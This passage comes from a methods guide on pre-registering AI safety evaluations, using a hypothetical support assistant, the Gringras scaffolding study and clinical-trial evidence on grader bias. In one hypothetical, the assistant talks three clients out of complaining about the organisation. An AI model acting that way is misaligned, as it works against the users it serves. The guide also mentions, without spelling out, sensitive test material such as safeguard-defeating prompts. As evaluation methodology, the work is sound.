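When researchers disclose their pilot history, they must also state whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it gave the expected result. For the support assistant, the history would include each draft of the new instructions that staff tried and any practice conversations the investigator graded while writing the rubric.

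Researchers who plan to check a result on several models or prompts list them all in advance and report every result. Vaccaro argues that reporting results from all of three models chosen beforehand provides much stronger evidence than reporting only the three successes out of six. The template also asks researchers to confirm that they have not begun collecting data, which makes a false registration harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

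Researchers also state whether they will share the raw outputs. An organisation can't publish its clients' conversations, but it can store them securely and offer access to an independent auditor.

#### An earlier form with two stages

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) had already adapted registration to machine learning. Researchers in that field train a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on a separate *test set*. The measurement is trustworthy only if they use the test set once, after making all their adjustments to the model.

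The choice of what to predict can make a model look excellent or mediocre. In Hofman's earlier work on predicting how widely social media posts would spread, a model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time. When predicting the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach ten re-posts, so a model can score well on the easier question by predicting "no" nearly every time.

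Hofman and colleagues split the registration into two stages. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, any exclusions and the measure of success. After training but before the final test, they add the finished model and its settings, list any changes to their earlier answers, and disclose whether they have already used the test data.

Six doctoral students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. All but one saw clear value in it, but the researchers had to remind several to commit to a choice instead of listing options. When asked what they would do if the final accuracy was disappointing, three described going back to the test data, which would defeat the form's purpose. Six students are too few to show how often this happens, but the form's logic evidently wasn't clear to all of them.

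The two-stage approach would work well for a small safety study with a model grader. The investigator can register the dimensions, rubric and thresholds before launch, then improve the grader's prompt using practice conversations. The investigator then locks that prompt in a second registration before the model scores any of the 80 real conversations.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

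Thomas and colleagues propose registering a study now and running the decisive analysis on the next suitable model. Researchers who do this have to define "suitable" precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether any new model qualifies. The definition can include a maximum price or a minimum score on another test, and it should cover what happens if a company launches a new family of models.

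The registration that Thomas and colleagues filed on 25 March 2026 covered general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not small or specialised versions. They planned to repeat a question once if the answer was unusable, and to exclude any model with more than half its answers unusable. The first model to qualify was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days after the filing.

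In the main trial, nearly three-quarters of false findings failed to carry over to the next model. That rate is based on few cases, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (53.5% to 87.5% for the peer reviews and 58.2% to 83.7% for the food diaries). The registered test on Grok 4.20 is even smaller, with seven false findings, one of them from the peer reviews.

A determined researcher might register whichever configuration gave the most extreme result, or the one that had produced false findings most often. When Thomas and colleagues simulated both strategies, at least 60% of the false findings still disappeared. They also built real differences into the diary data to check that the method would not hide true effects. The next model detected these differences about as often as the original model did on a fresh sample.

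Waiting for a new model without registering would offer much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration produced a false finding with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search the configurations could have found a false result.

#### When a small deployment study can use this method

The method works best when the language model is a measuring instrument. Thomas and colleagues used models to study peer reviews and diaries, so one capable model could replace another. But a safety evaluation usually concerns one system, and the organisation can't find out whether the assistant its clients use today is safe by testing next month's model.

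It could still be useful if the organisation plans to upgrade. The investigator could register a set of test questions and passing thresholds, then run the questions on the first eligible new model before any client uses it.

A study with a model grader could also use it. The organisation would keep the 80 conversations and have the next eligible model grade them, so nobody could have adjusted the grading prompt to suit that model. The new grader might be worse than the old one, but the template lets researchers require a model to pass other tasks first. One such task could be scoring practice conversations whose correct grades the investigator has already registered.

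The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days, but the longest gap between releases was seven weeks. An organisation shouldn't leave clients with a possibly dangerous assistant for that long just to get a cleaner test. If a person is grading new conversations with real clients, the organisation doesn't need to wait.

### Proving when the plan was written

Readers need a date they can trust. A file's "last modified" date is weak evidence because its owner can change it, and the same is true of a version history that exists only on the investigator's computer. There are several better options:

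| Method | Who confirms the date | Who can read the plan before the results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registration | The registry | Anyone | It reveals the tests |
| Embargoed registration | The registry | The authors and people they choose | Nobody else can comment on the plan before the study |
| Published hash of the file | The site or journal that published the hash | Only people who have the file | Readers can't check it until the authors release the file |
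| Sealed copy with a third party | The third party | The third party, if the authors allow it | Readers must trust the third party |

AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework (OSF) issue time-stamped registrations, which authors can publish immediately or keep private at first. Authors who file privately could register several plans and reveal only the one that matches the results. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, while OSF makes registrations public when the embargo ends.

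Public registration is the obvious choice for most of the support assistant's plan because it lets other people spot problems while there is still time to fix them. Carro and colleagues add that it discourages people from registering a study they have already finished, since a reviewer might ask for changes they could no longer make.

#### Using a hash

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters for a file of any length, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. It is designed to make it practically impossible to reconstruct a file from its hash or to create a different file with the same hash. An investigator can therefore publish a plan's hash now and the plan itself later. Readers can then check that the released plan produces the published hash.

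Gumus (2026), working alone, used this method in *EvidenceAgentBench*, which tested how well AI agents answer medical questions by searching the research literature. A language model graded the answers, and Gumus wanted physicians to grade 52 of them to check the model's grading. Gumus selected and froze those 52 answers on 6 November 2026, before any physician had contributed. The paper, dated 27 November, includes a hash of the list describing the sample and fixes the analysis, including the rule for deciding which of two model graders will be primary.

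When Gumus releases the sample, anyone will be able to confirm that it matches the published hash. The hash doesn't prove that the sample existed on 6 November, because the public repository starts with a snapshot from the time of the paper. The earlier history is private because it contains material that the physicians must not see. Readers can be sure only that the sample existed when the paper came out, but that is early enough, since the physicians had not started grading.

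The same paper describes other plans that Gumus wrote before earlier parts of the study, such as a rerun that gave the agents more time to search. The paper also reports the rerun's results, so for now readers have to take Gumus's word that the plan came first. Gumus states that the study was not registered.

An investigator can avoid this problem by posting the hash on a public registry on the day the plan is final. A hash on its own also can't show how many other plans the investigator froze. If the file is short and predictable, someone might guess its contents and confirm the guess by calculating the hash, so it's worth adding a line of random characters to the file before hashing it.

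### Registering tests that are unsafe to publish

Some evaluations contain material that could cause harm if it became public, such as questions that test whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, or prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. Other test questions are harmless but become less useful after publication, because future models may learn the answers during training. Carro and colleagues allow private filing but leave the handling of dangerous information outside the scope of their protocol.

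In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, described its own form of pre-registration in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Staff design an evaluation, review it and approve both the experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model. The plan covers the risks, tasks, scoring, analysis and headline claims they expect to make.

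The institute's reasons are largely practical. Evaluators may have little time before a company releases a model, and doing this work early gives research directors and outside advisers time to check its quality. But drafting headlines in advance could encourage staff to look for the result they predicted. A small team can reduce that risk by drafting one headline for each possible conclusion.

Vaccaro considers it essential to register the final prompts and model settings, but UK AISI does not register them. The approaches differ partly because they address different questions. To find the most dangerous thing a model can do, testers need to try many prompts, since a poor one could make a dangerous model look harmless. UK AISI registers its procedure for this search and uses separate tasks for tuning and testing, so that the tuning doesn't inflate the final scores. An investigator who wants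 to know how often an assistant gives unsafe advice in ordinary use doesn't have this reason to leave the prompts open.

The institute also limits sensitive information to staff who need it, and uses code names for companies and testing exercises. It describes an internal process with some outside advice, so the public has to trust the institute that the plan came first.

A small team can give readers more to check by splitting its registration into a public part and a confidential file. The public part contains the dimensions, the number of tests of each kind, the sampling rule, the analysis, the thresholds and a hash of the confidential file. The file contains the exact test questions and any parts of the rubric that would reveal them. If the team can never publish the file, readers will have nothing to compare the hash with, so someone independent, with secure storage, should hold a copy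 and be willing to confirm that the team used the tests it registered.

Very little in the support assistant's plan needs this protection. Its borderline examples are invented, and its questions come from real clients after launch. If the standing instructions include confidential business details, the organisation can put the full instructions in the confidential file and publish everything else.

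## When the plan changes after deployment

Once the support assistant is live, the registered plan can become impossible or unwise to follow. The supplier may replace the language model, and clients may use the assistant in ways nobody expected. A *deviation* is any difference between the registered plan and what the investigator did. An *amendment* is a deviation that the investigator records, with a date, before seeing any results it could affect. Readers can then be confident that the results did not prompt the change.

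The investigator can stop the study, amend the plan before looking at the results, or keep the plan and report findings on the new issue as exploratory. An investigator who grades conversations as they arrive will soon have seen results and can no longer amend the plan blind, so it is better to collect all 80 before grading any. Someone still has to watch a live assistant for dangerous replies, but a colleague can do that and tell the investigator only when the organisation needs to act.

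### Four reasons for a change

If the provider updates the model after only a handful of conversations, the investigator should probably stop and register a new study. The investigator loses little data, and the organisation needs to know about the assistant its clients will use. If the update comes late in the study, an amendment makes more sense. Because the organisation assigns conversations at random, the update reaches both sets of instructions at once and favours neither. The investigator can keep all the conversations and promise to report a separate count of those from before the update.

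Users may behave in ways the plan didn't anticipate. For example, one client might open six conversations about the same problem in an afternoon. Because the plan counts conversations, this client could supply six of the 80. The investigator can amend the plan to count only each client's first conversation and continue until there are 40 per version. This is a good reason for a change because it doesn't depend on the grades. If the investigator has already graded the conversations, the main result should still use the registered count, with the result from the other count reported beside it.

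**A rubric proves unusable.** Suppose the rubric defines an invented fact as any statement that does not appear in the organisation's own documents. After grading a dozen conversations, the investigator finds that the assistant often says true things that the documents don't mention, so following the rubric would produce many false alarms. The investigator should write a new rule, date it, and regrade every conversation. Because the rule changed after the investigator had seen some of the data, the counts for this dimension become exploratory. If this is the primary dimension, the investigator should also report the score under the registered rule, as long as that rule can be applied.

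**An unforeseen harm appears.** While grading, the investigator notices that the assistant talked three clients out of complaining about the organisation. None of the five dimensions covers this, but the report must still include it, labelled as found during grading.

The investigator should define the new harm in writing and search all 80 conversations for it. Suppose all three cases occurred under the new instructions. This would happen about 12% of the time even if the instructions made no difference, so the result can't show that they caused the harm. The result is still a good reason to register the harm as a dimension in the next study. If the harm could injure someone, the organisation should withdraw the version at once, even if that ends the study.

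### Judging a change by its effect on the test

Lakens (2024), in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration*, judges deviations by their effect on a test's severity, meaning its chance of exposing a false claim. A deviation can reduce a test's severity, but it can also increase it or make the conclusion more valid. Lakens discusses five situations: unforeseen events, errors in the registration, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and false auxiliary hypotheses. An auxiliary hypothesis is a background claim that the test relies on, such as that a set of questions measures what its name suggests.

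Suppose the investigator finds no clear difference with 40 conversations per version, collects 40 more for each, and tests again. If the new instructions change nothing, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 8%, because the second test adds another opportunity for one. If the investigator had instead decided on 80 per version before grading any, the total would have been the same but the chance would have stayed at 5%, and the study would have been better at detecting a real reduction than with 40.

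Readers want to know whether the investigator would have made the same change if the results had been different. Nobody can observe that, so the best available substitute is a dated record of what the investigator knew when making the change.

*Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers a rule for researchers who are unsure whether to deviate from their plan. A deviation is probably justifiable if the study can't proceed without it, or if it unequivocally improves the research. Otherwise, researchers should follow the plan and report the alternative analysis alongside. Some changes are hard to defend, such as switching from a test for differences in either direction to a test for differences only in the hoped-for direction.

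They advise against updating a registration once results are known, because later changes belong in the final report. Earlier changes can go on the registry. In *Update your preregistration*, the research archive PsychArchives tells researchers who have not yet had access to their data to submit a new version. The new version gets its own date, and the old one stays on record.

### Safety Under Scaffolding: a large study by one author

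*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how these problems arise in AI safety research. Gringras asked whether safety scores measured on a bare language model still hold when developers wrap it in a *scaffold*, which is software that organises how the model works through a task. Gringras, a physician and the sole author, did the work during a master's degree in public health. The study's plan is on the OSF registry.

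Six models answered test questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, the handling of harmful and harmless requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112 of them. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, about four-fifths of the total, and a language model graded the rest.

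Averaged over the benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The share was almost the same under ReAct (75.1%) and the multi-agent scaffold (75.0%), but dropped to 68.6% under map-reduce. Gringras had registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in either direction. The declines for ReAct and multi-agent were statistically significant but within that margin. Without a registered margin, a researcher could have presented the same numbers as evidence of harm or of safety.

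Map-reduce lowered scores by an average of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), which amounts to one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. But the effect varied widely. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8.

Some of the fall also comes from how the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions. When a model split a question into parts, the parts usually left out the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, while Llama 4 recovered none.

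#### The questions that did not measure sycophancy

The original registration included 500 questions that Gringras believed tested sycophancy, but they were about AI systems, for example whether the model uses self-attention (a standard component of language models). A wrong answer to such a question is a factual error rather than sycophancy. In Lakens's terms, an auxiliary hypothesis had failed.

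Gringras added a new benchmark in an addendum to the registration. The new questions describe a user with strong opinions and test whether the model agrees with them. Gringras kept the old questions as a control, to check whether scaffolds interfere with a task unrelated to safety. This seems the right choice, because keeping the old name would have followed the plan but misled readers, and deleting the questions would have hidden the mistake.

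The swap made little difference to the main result. Map-reduce raised the average score by 0.4 points on the new questions and lowered it by 0.8 on the old ones, so neither set could have produced the overall fall. The overall score still fell when Gringras left out sycophancy.

The timing of the addendum matters more for one of the smaller results. Gringras made four predictions about particular benchmarks, and only one came true: the multi-agent scaffold reduced sycophancy, by 2.1 points. That result comes from the replacement questions. Gringras had collected some answers to the old questions before replacing them, but those answers could reveal little about how models would respond to the new ones. To tell whether the prediction was a real one, readers need to know whether the addendum came before the new answers. The paper gives neither date, so readers have to compare the addendum's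 time stamp on OSF with the dates in the data.

Gringras mentions the swap several times in the text, but the paper's table of nine deviations omits it and doesn't show when each change took place. A reader who checked only the table would miss the most important change to what the study measured.

#### What registration caught

Gringras registered a language model as the grader for the benchmark on harmful and harmless requests. An earlier version of the paper instead used a program that searched answers for typical refusal phrases. The October 2026 version returns to the registered method and compares the two. The phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it flagged 39.3% of a scaffold's intermediate answers as leaking information, whereas the language model flagged 4.4%. Readers could compare the paper with the registered plan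 to see that the scoring had changed.

It also made the failed predictions visible. Gringras had predicted that scaffolds would leave truthfulness unchanged, and map-reduce lowered it by 19.3 points.

The deviation table also lists some changes that could have affected the results. The plan allowed scaffolded answers to be twice as long as direct ones, but a configuration error gave them all the shorter limit. This may have cut off more of the scaffolded answers and made scaffolds look worse. Gringras also replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler one and did not fit the original for comparison. The choice of model can hardly explain a fall of 7.3 points, but it could affect whether a difference of 0.8 counts as significant.

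#### What registration missed

Registration did not reveal that the sycophancy questions measured something else, and it did not prevent coding errors. In a side test of ready-made agent frameworks, the scoring program looked for a capital letter as the model's answer and sometimes picked up the pronoun "I". This produced a 48-point gap between two frameworks, which shrank to 15 points when Gringras fixed the program. Another error left the answer options out of the prompts, so no model could choose "unknown" and all appeared biased. Gringras found both errors by reading the raw text.

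A further 2,000 sycophancy answers recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gringras excluded them, which left no sycophancy results for Gemini. A live assistant's replies could also be attributed to the wrong model, so the support assistant's investigator should save the model version with every reply.

In the introduction, Gringras also discloses having built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. No registration could remove this problem. When Opus is excluded from the results, the fall under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. The way the software words its prompts or reads answers could still create subtler advantages, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using another model.

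#### A frozen design that is still exploratory

The map-reduce results led Gringras to suspect that question format affects safety scores. In a new experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, giving 4,400 answers. Scores on the open-ended versions were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. A program scored one format and a language model scored the other, so part of each gap may come from the difference in scoring method.

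Gringras froze this design before collecting the answers but labels the experiment exploratory. The label is cautious, since a design fixed before the data exist could count as confirmatory. But the idea for the experiment came from the main results. The paper also lists no registration for it, so readers have to trust Gringras about when the design was frozen.

Gringras registered another experiment, with 14,400 answers, separately but did not follow the plan. The plan called for fresh questions, but Gringras reused 600 from the main study, kept answers that the plan would have excluded, and did not run the registered tests. The paper therefore presents the results as descriptive. A reader who relied on the registration number alone would have trusted this experiment too much.

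### How often researchers disclose deviations

Gringras's account is unusually open. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked every article that had earned a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans. Claesen and colleagues set aside 11 of the plans because they lacked basic details or because it was unclear which document was the final version. Two raters compared the other 27 with the published studies.

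| Result of the comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| No deviations | 2 |
| Deviations, all disclosed | 1 |
| Deviations, some disclosed | 15 |
| Deviations, none fully disclosed | 9 |

Of the 27 studies, 24 (89%) had at least one deviation from its plan that the article did not fully disclose. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12), and both kinds of change can easily alter a result.

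The true rate may be higher, because Claesen and colleagues gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt. They asked the original authors to check the assessments and corrected 14 of 162. Authors explained that reviewers had requested changes, the plan contained mistakes, or a detail had seemed too minor to mention. Claesen and colleagues do not claim that anyone deliberately hid a deviation, and they did not measure how much the deviations affected the results.

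The sample is small and comes from a time when registration was new to psychology. But *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, a later comparison of 300 studies with their plans, also found that undisclosed deviations were frequent. No comparable count exists for small AI safety studies. Few of them have a journal editor or reviewer to compare the report with the plan, so there is little reason to expect fewer undisclosed deviations.

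Some researchers may not report a deviation because they fear it will count against them. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how deviations affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (a significant negative impact) to 5 (a significant positive one). Deviations that authors had reported and explained averaged 3.3, slightly above the midpoint, while those that came to light only during review averaged 1.3. Only a fifth of the editors invited took part, and they may have been especially interested in registration.

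### A deviation table for the support assistant

Good disclosure can be very short. One article that Claesen and colleagues examined reported that the researchers had planned to recruit 80 children but recruited 81 by mistake. When there are several deviations, a table is easier to check than remarks scattered through the text. Willroth and Atherton provide a template for recording the original wording, the change, the reason, the timing and the likely effect on readers' interpretation. It has a separate part for *unregistered steps*, which are decisions the plan should have covered but didn't.

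A simpler version for the support assistant could look like this. The last row is an unregistered step.

| Planned | Done | When decided | Results known? | Likely effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model version throughout | The provider updated the model after 28 conversations per version. The investigator kept all 80 and counted the earlier ones separately. | During collection | No | Small. Before the update, unsafe advice occurred in 7 of 28 conversations under the old instructions and 3 of 28 under the new. |
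| First 40 eligible conversations per version | First conversation from each client only, up to 40 per version | During collection | No | Makes the result more valid, because one client can't count several times. |
| Any statement missing from the organisation's documents is an invented fact | New rule: only false statements count. The investigator regraded all 80 conversations. | After grading 12 conversations | In part | None on unsafe advice. The counts of invented facts are exploratory. |
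| Five dimensions | Added a count of conversations in which the assistant discouraged a complaint: 0 of 40 old, 3 of 40 new | During grading | In part | None on unsafe advice, but it weakens any broader claim that the new version is safer. Exploratory. |
| No rule for languages the investigator can't read | Translated two conversations by machine, one per version, and graded both as safe | During grading | In part | Small. If both were unsafe, the counts would be 11 and 5 instead of 10 and 4, and the difference would still be 15 percentage points. |

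The investigator should fill in each row on the day of the decision, because it is easy to misremember later what was known at the time. Where possible, the last column should contain numbers, such as the counts of 11 and 5, so that readers can judge the effect for themselves instead of having to trust a statement like "this had little effect".

None of these changes alters the definition of unsafe advice, so the main comparison can remain confirmatory. Suppose instead that the investigator had counted 10 and 4 unsafe replies, decided that one kind of reply was harmless, and counted again. The table would then have to show that the results were fully known when the definition changed, and the report would have to keep the registered count as the main result.

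## How a single grader distorts results

The support assistant's counts of 10 and 4 depend on the judgement of one investigator, who knows which version produced each reply.

Some grading errors distort the rates for both versions by a similar amount, so they favour neither. Other errors mainly affect one version and can produce a difference where none exists.

### Where the errors come from

**Random slips** happen when the grader misreads a reply or ticks the wrong box. They are equally likely under either version, but they tend to push a low rate up. If 4 of 40 conversations are unsafe, the grader has 36 chances to flag a safe one by mistake and only 4 chances to miss an unsafe one.

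A strict grader flags more conversations under both versions, and a lenient one flags fewer. This difference matters most when the organisation wants to know whether the assistant meets a fixed standard, such as giving unsafe advice in no more than 5% of conversations.

A grader's standards can drift over an afternoon as the grader tires or gets used to bad replies. The damage depends on the order of grading. Suppose there are 40 conversations from each of two versions, and 8 in each set are truly unsafe. The grader catches every unsafe conversation in the first 40 graded but only three-quarters of them in the last 40. If the grader sees all the old version's conversations first, the counts will be 8 for the old version and 6 for the new one. If the investigator shuffles the two sets together, the counts will be about 7 each.

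A single grader's reading of the rubric can create a difference between two versions of an assistant, even if the grader doesn't know which version wrote each reply. The registered definition covers replies in which the assistant "recommends or approves" a dangerous action. Suppose a client asks about stopping a medicine, and the assistant answers that many people stop once they feel better. One careful reader would call that approval and another wouldn't. If such replies are equally common under both versions, either reading changes both counts by about the same amount. But new instructions often change how an assistant phrases things. If they discourage direct recommendations, most of the indirect replies will come from the new version, and a grader who reads "approves" narrowly won't count them.

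Observer bias can affect honest investigators. One who hopes the new instructions work may excuse borderline replies without realising it. These errors are likely to favour the new instructions, because that is the version the investigator wants to succeed.

### What equal errors do to a real difference

Two numbers describe how accurate a grader is. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly unsafe conversations that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of truly safe ones that the grader passes. If the true unsafe rate is p, the grader will on average report:

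observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, subtracting one version's observed rate from the other's gives:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

On average, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 reduces any real difference to 0.75 of its true size. Suppose 12 of 40 conversations are truly unsafe under the old instructions and 4 of 40 under the new ones. Under the old instructions, the grader correctly flags an average of 9.6 of the 12 unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 1.4 of the other 28, for a total of 11. Under the new ones, it correctly flags an average of 3.2 of the 4 and wrongly flags 1.8 of the other 36, for a total of 5. The measured difference is therefore 15 percentage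 points, although the true difference is 20.

Graders with very different habits can shrink the difference by the same amount:

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged, old version | Flagged, new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 (30%) | 4 (10%) | 20 points |
| Errs in both directions | 0.80 | 0.95 | 11 (27.5%) | 5 (12.5%) | 15 points |
| Strict | 1.00 | 0.75 | 19 (47.5%) | 13 (32.5%) | 15 points |
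| Lenient | 0.75 | 1.00 | 9 (22.5%) | 3 (7.5%) | 15 points |

The strict grader would report that about a third of conversations under the new instructions are unsafe, and the lenient grader about one in thirteen. An organisation deciding whether the assistant is safe enough to keep running could reach opposite decisions depending on which grader it used. Both graders find the same improvement, however, and it is smaller than the real one.

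Equal errors can't systematically create a difference, because the factor multiplies a true difference of zero. But they can hide a real difference, so careless grading helps anyone who wants to show that a change did no harm. In a study large enough to test an equivalence margin of 5 points, a true difference of 6 points would look like 4.5, which is within the margin.

False alarms are a particular problem when the harm is rare. Suppose the assistant discloses personal data in 20 of 1,000 conversations. A grader with the same sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.95) would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so about three-quarters of the flags would be false. A grader can also miss real cases. The investigator found no disclosures in the 40 conversations under the new instructions, but if there had been one, a grader with this sensitivity would have had a 20% chance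 of missing it.

### How a difference can appear from nothing

The study's counts of 10 and 4 could arise even if the new instructions changed nothing and 8 of 40 conversations were truly unsafe under each version. The investigator might read the old version's replies with suspicion and flag all 8 unsafe conversations plus 2 of the 32 safe ones, giving 10. Under the new version, the investigator might excuse 4 of the 8 unsafe conversations and flag no safe ones, giving 4.

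When the true rate p is the same for both versions, the false difference is:

p × (old sensitivity − new sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (new specificity − old specificity)

The grader's errors shift the measured difference in the new version's favor by 0.20 × (1.00 − 0.50) + 0.80 × (1.00 − 0.9375) = 0.10 + 0.05, or 15 percentage points. Ten of those points come from marking unsafe conversations as safe under the new version, and five come from marking safe conversations as unsafe under the old one.

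Six wrong grades out of 80 were enough to produce this result. The other 74 (92.5%) were correct, so someone who checked a few conversations might well find no errors. The counts also don't show why the investigator made the errors. The investigator may have excused the four conversations out of hope, or because they contained indirect replies that a narrow reading of the rubric allows.

Unequal errors can hide a real improvement as well. An investigator who is anxious to seem fair might grade the new version too harshly.

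### Why more conversations don't help

If the organisation collected 400 conversations per version and the investigator kept the same habits, 80 would be truly unsafe under each version, but the investigator would flag about 100 and 40. The rates would still be 25% and 10%. Although the true difference is zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 20 points, so the investigator would have to claim a reduction in unsafe advice under the registered rules. With only 40 conversations per version, the interval is wide enough to include zero.

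Collecting more data also doesn't restore a difference that equal errors have shrunk. True counts of 120 and 40 would become 110 and 50.

An ordinary confidence interval can't reveal either problem, because it is calculated as if every grade were correct. To learn about the grader's habits, the investigator needs information beyond the grades themselves, such as a second person's judgement of the same conversations.

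### Evidence from trials with two kinds of assessor

Medical researchers have measured observer bias by having two assessors judge the same patients. One assessor knows which treatment each patient received, and the other is blinded. Comparing their judgements shows how much knowing the treatment affects the assessment.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, combined data from 21 randomised clinical trials with 4,391 patients in total. Each trial had a yes-or-no outcome, usually one that required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

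Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the results using *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. For the support assistant, the odds of unsafe advice are 4 to 36 under the new instructions and 10 to 30 under the old ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.33. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. For each trial, they divided the unblinded assessor's odds ratio by the blinded assessor's. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessor made the treatment look better.

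The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so graders who knew the treatment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. A bias of that size could turn true counts of 10 and 6 for the support assistant into 10 and 4.

The trials seem to contain both errors shared by the treatment and control groups and errors that differed between them. In the control groups, the unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer treatment failures than the blinded ones (563 against 686), which could be general leniency. Among patients who received the new treatment, they recorded 35% fewer (421 against 649), and this extra leniency made the treatments look better than they were.

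In a typical trial, changing only about 3% of the unblinded assessments would have removed the gap. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. They disagreed more often about treated patients (28%) than about controls (16%), which a single figure for agreement would not show.

Scores on a scale are vulnerable too. A 2013 review covered 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, that used subjective scales such as ratings of illness severity. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68% of the effect that blinded assessors found (95% confidence interval 14% to 230%). The same bias would add 29% to a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations and more than double a small effect of 0.2. The trial with the largest bias used a scale that assessors normally agree on closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement),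 so a well-tested rubric doesn't guarantee fair grading.

A 2025 review found 66 trials of this kind, with 9,451 patients. Its main estimate, from the 43 trials with usable data (7,055 patients), was an average ratio of odds ratios of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.92). The review included trials from earlier reviews, so it isn't a wholly independent confirmation. The bias seemed larger in industry-funded trials, where the ratio was 0.57. That would fit the idea that a stake in the result affects judgement, but neither this review nor Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that bias clearly increased with the assessor's own involvement in the trial.

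In every trial that Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined, the two assessments may have differed in some way besides blinding. For example, one assessor might examine a wound while the other saw only a photograph. If the blinded assessor had less information and made more errors in both groups, the blinded result would underestimate the treatment's effect, which would account for part of the apparent exaggeration in the unblinded result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear sign that these differences affected their results, but with 21 trials they could easily have missed such an effect.

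### Why another kind of study found no bias

In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared trials that used blinded assessors with other trials of similar treatments that didn't. Across 397 trials with outcomes that depend on an assessor's judgement, about half of them blinded, they detected no exaggeration of treatment effects. The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18). Even for the most subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.10, although that estimate was very uncertain.

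Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by the result and discuss several ways in which their method could have missed a real bias.

The trials may have differed in other ways. Suppose researchers who don't use blinding also tend to run their trials in everyday conditions, where treatments work less well. The weaker real effects could then cancel out the assessors' exaggeration. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted separately for four other features, including trial size and whether patients knew their treatment, and the ratio stayed between 1.02 and 1.04. They could not adjust for every difference, but they expected most to make the bias look larger.

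Some trials described as blinded may not have been blinded in practice, because the assessor guessed the treatment or the published description was wrong. Like equal grading errors, putting these trials in the wrong group makes the two groups look more alike.

The choice of trials also matters. The method works only where some researchers used blinded assessors and others didn't, so it leaves out fields where everyone uses blinding because the danger of bias is obvious. Trials with two assessors are also unusual, and some researchers may have added the second assessor because they already suspected bias.

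Moustgaard and colleagues' result is also less decisive than 1.01 suggests, since the interval includes an average exaggeration of up to 14%. Other comparisons between trials have given varied results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four and also found a ratio of 1.01, but these mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, on which an assessor's hopes should have little influence. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled twelve and found 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.96). For trials that compared two assessors directly, they found 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92).

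An average ratio of roughly 0.9 is just about compatible with all these overall estimates. A bias of that size would change the support assistant's result by less than one conversation. But averages are only partly reassuring for a single study. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' review, the ratio in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Chance explains some of that spread, but Pitre and colleagues also point out that the bias may run in different directions in different trials. If it does, an average close to 1 could hide large errors.

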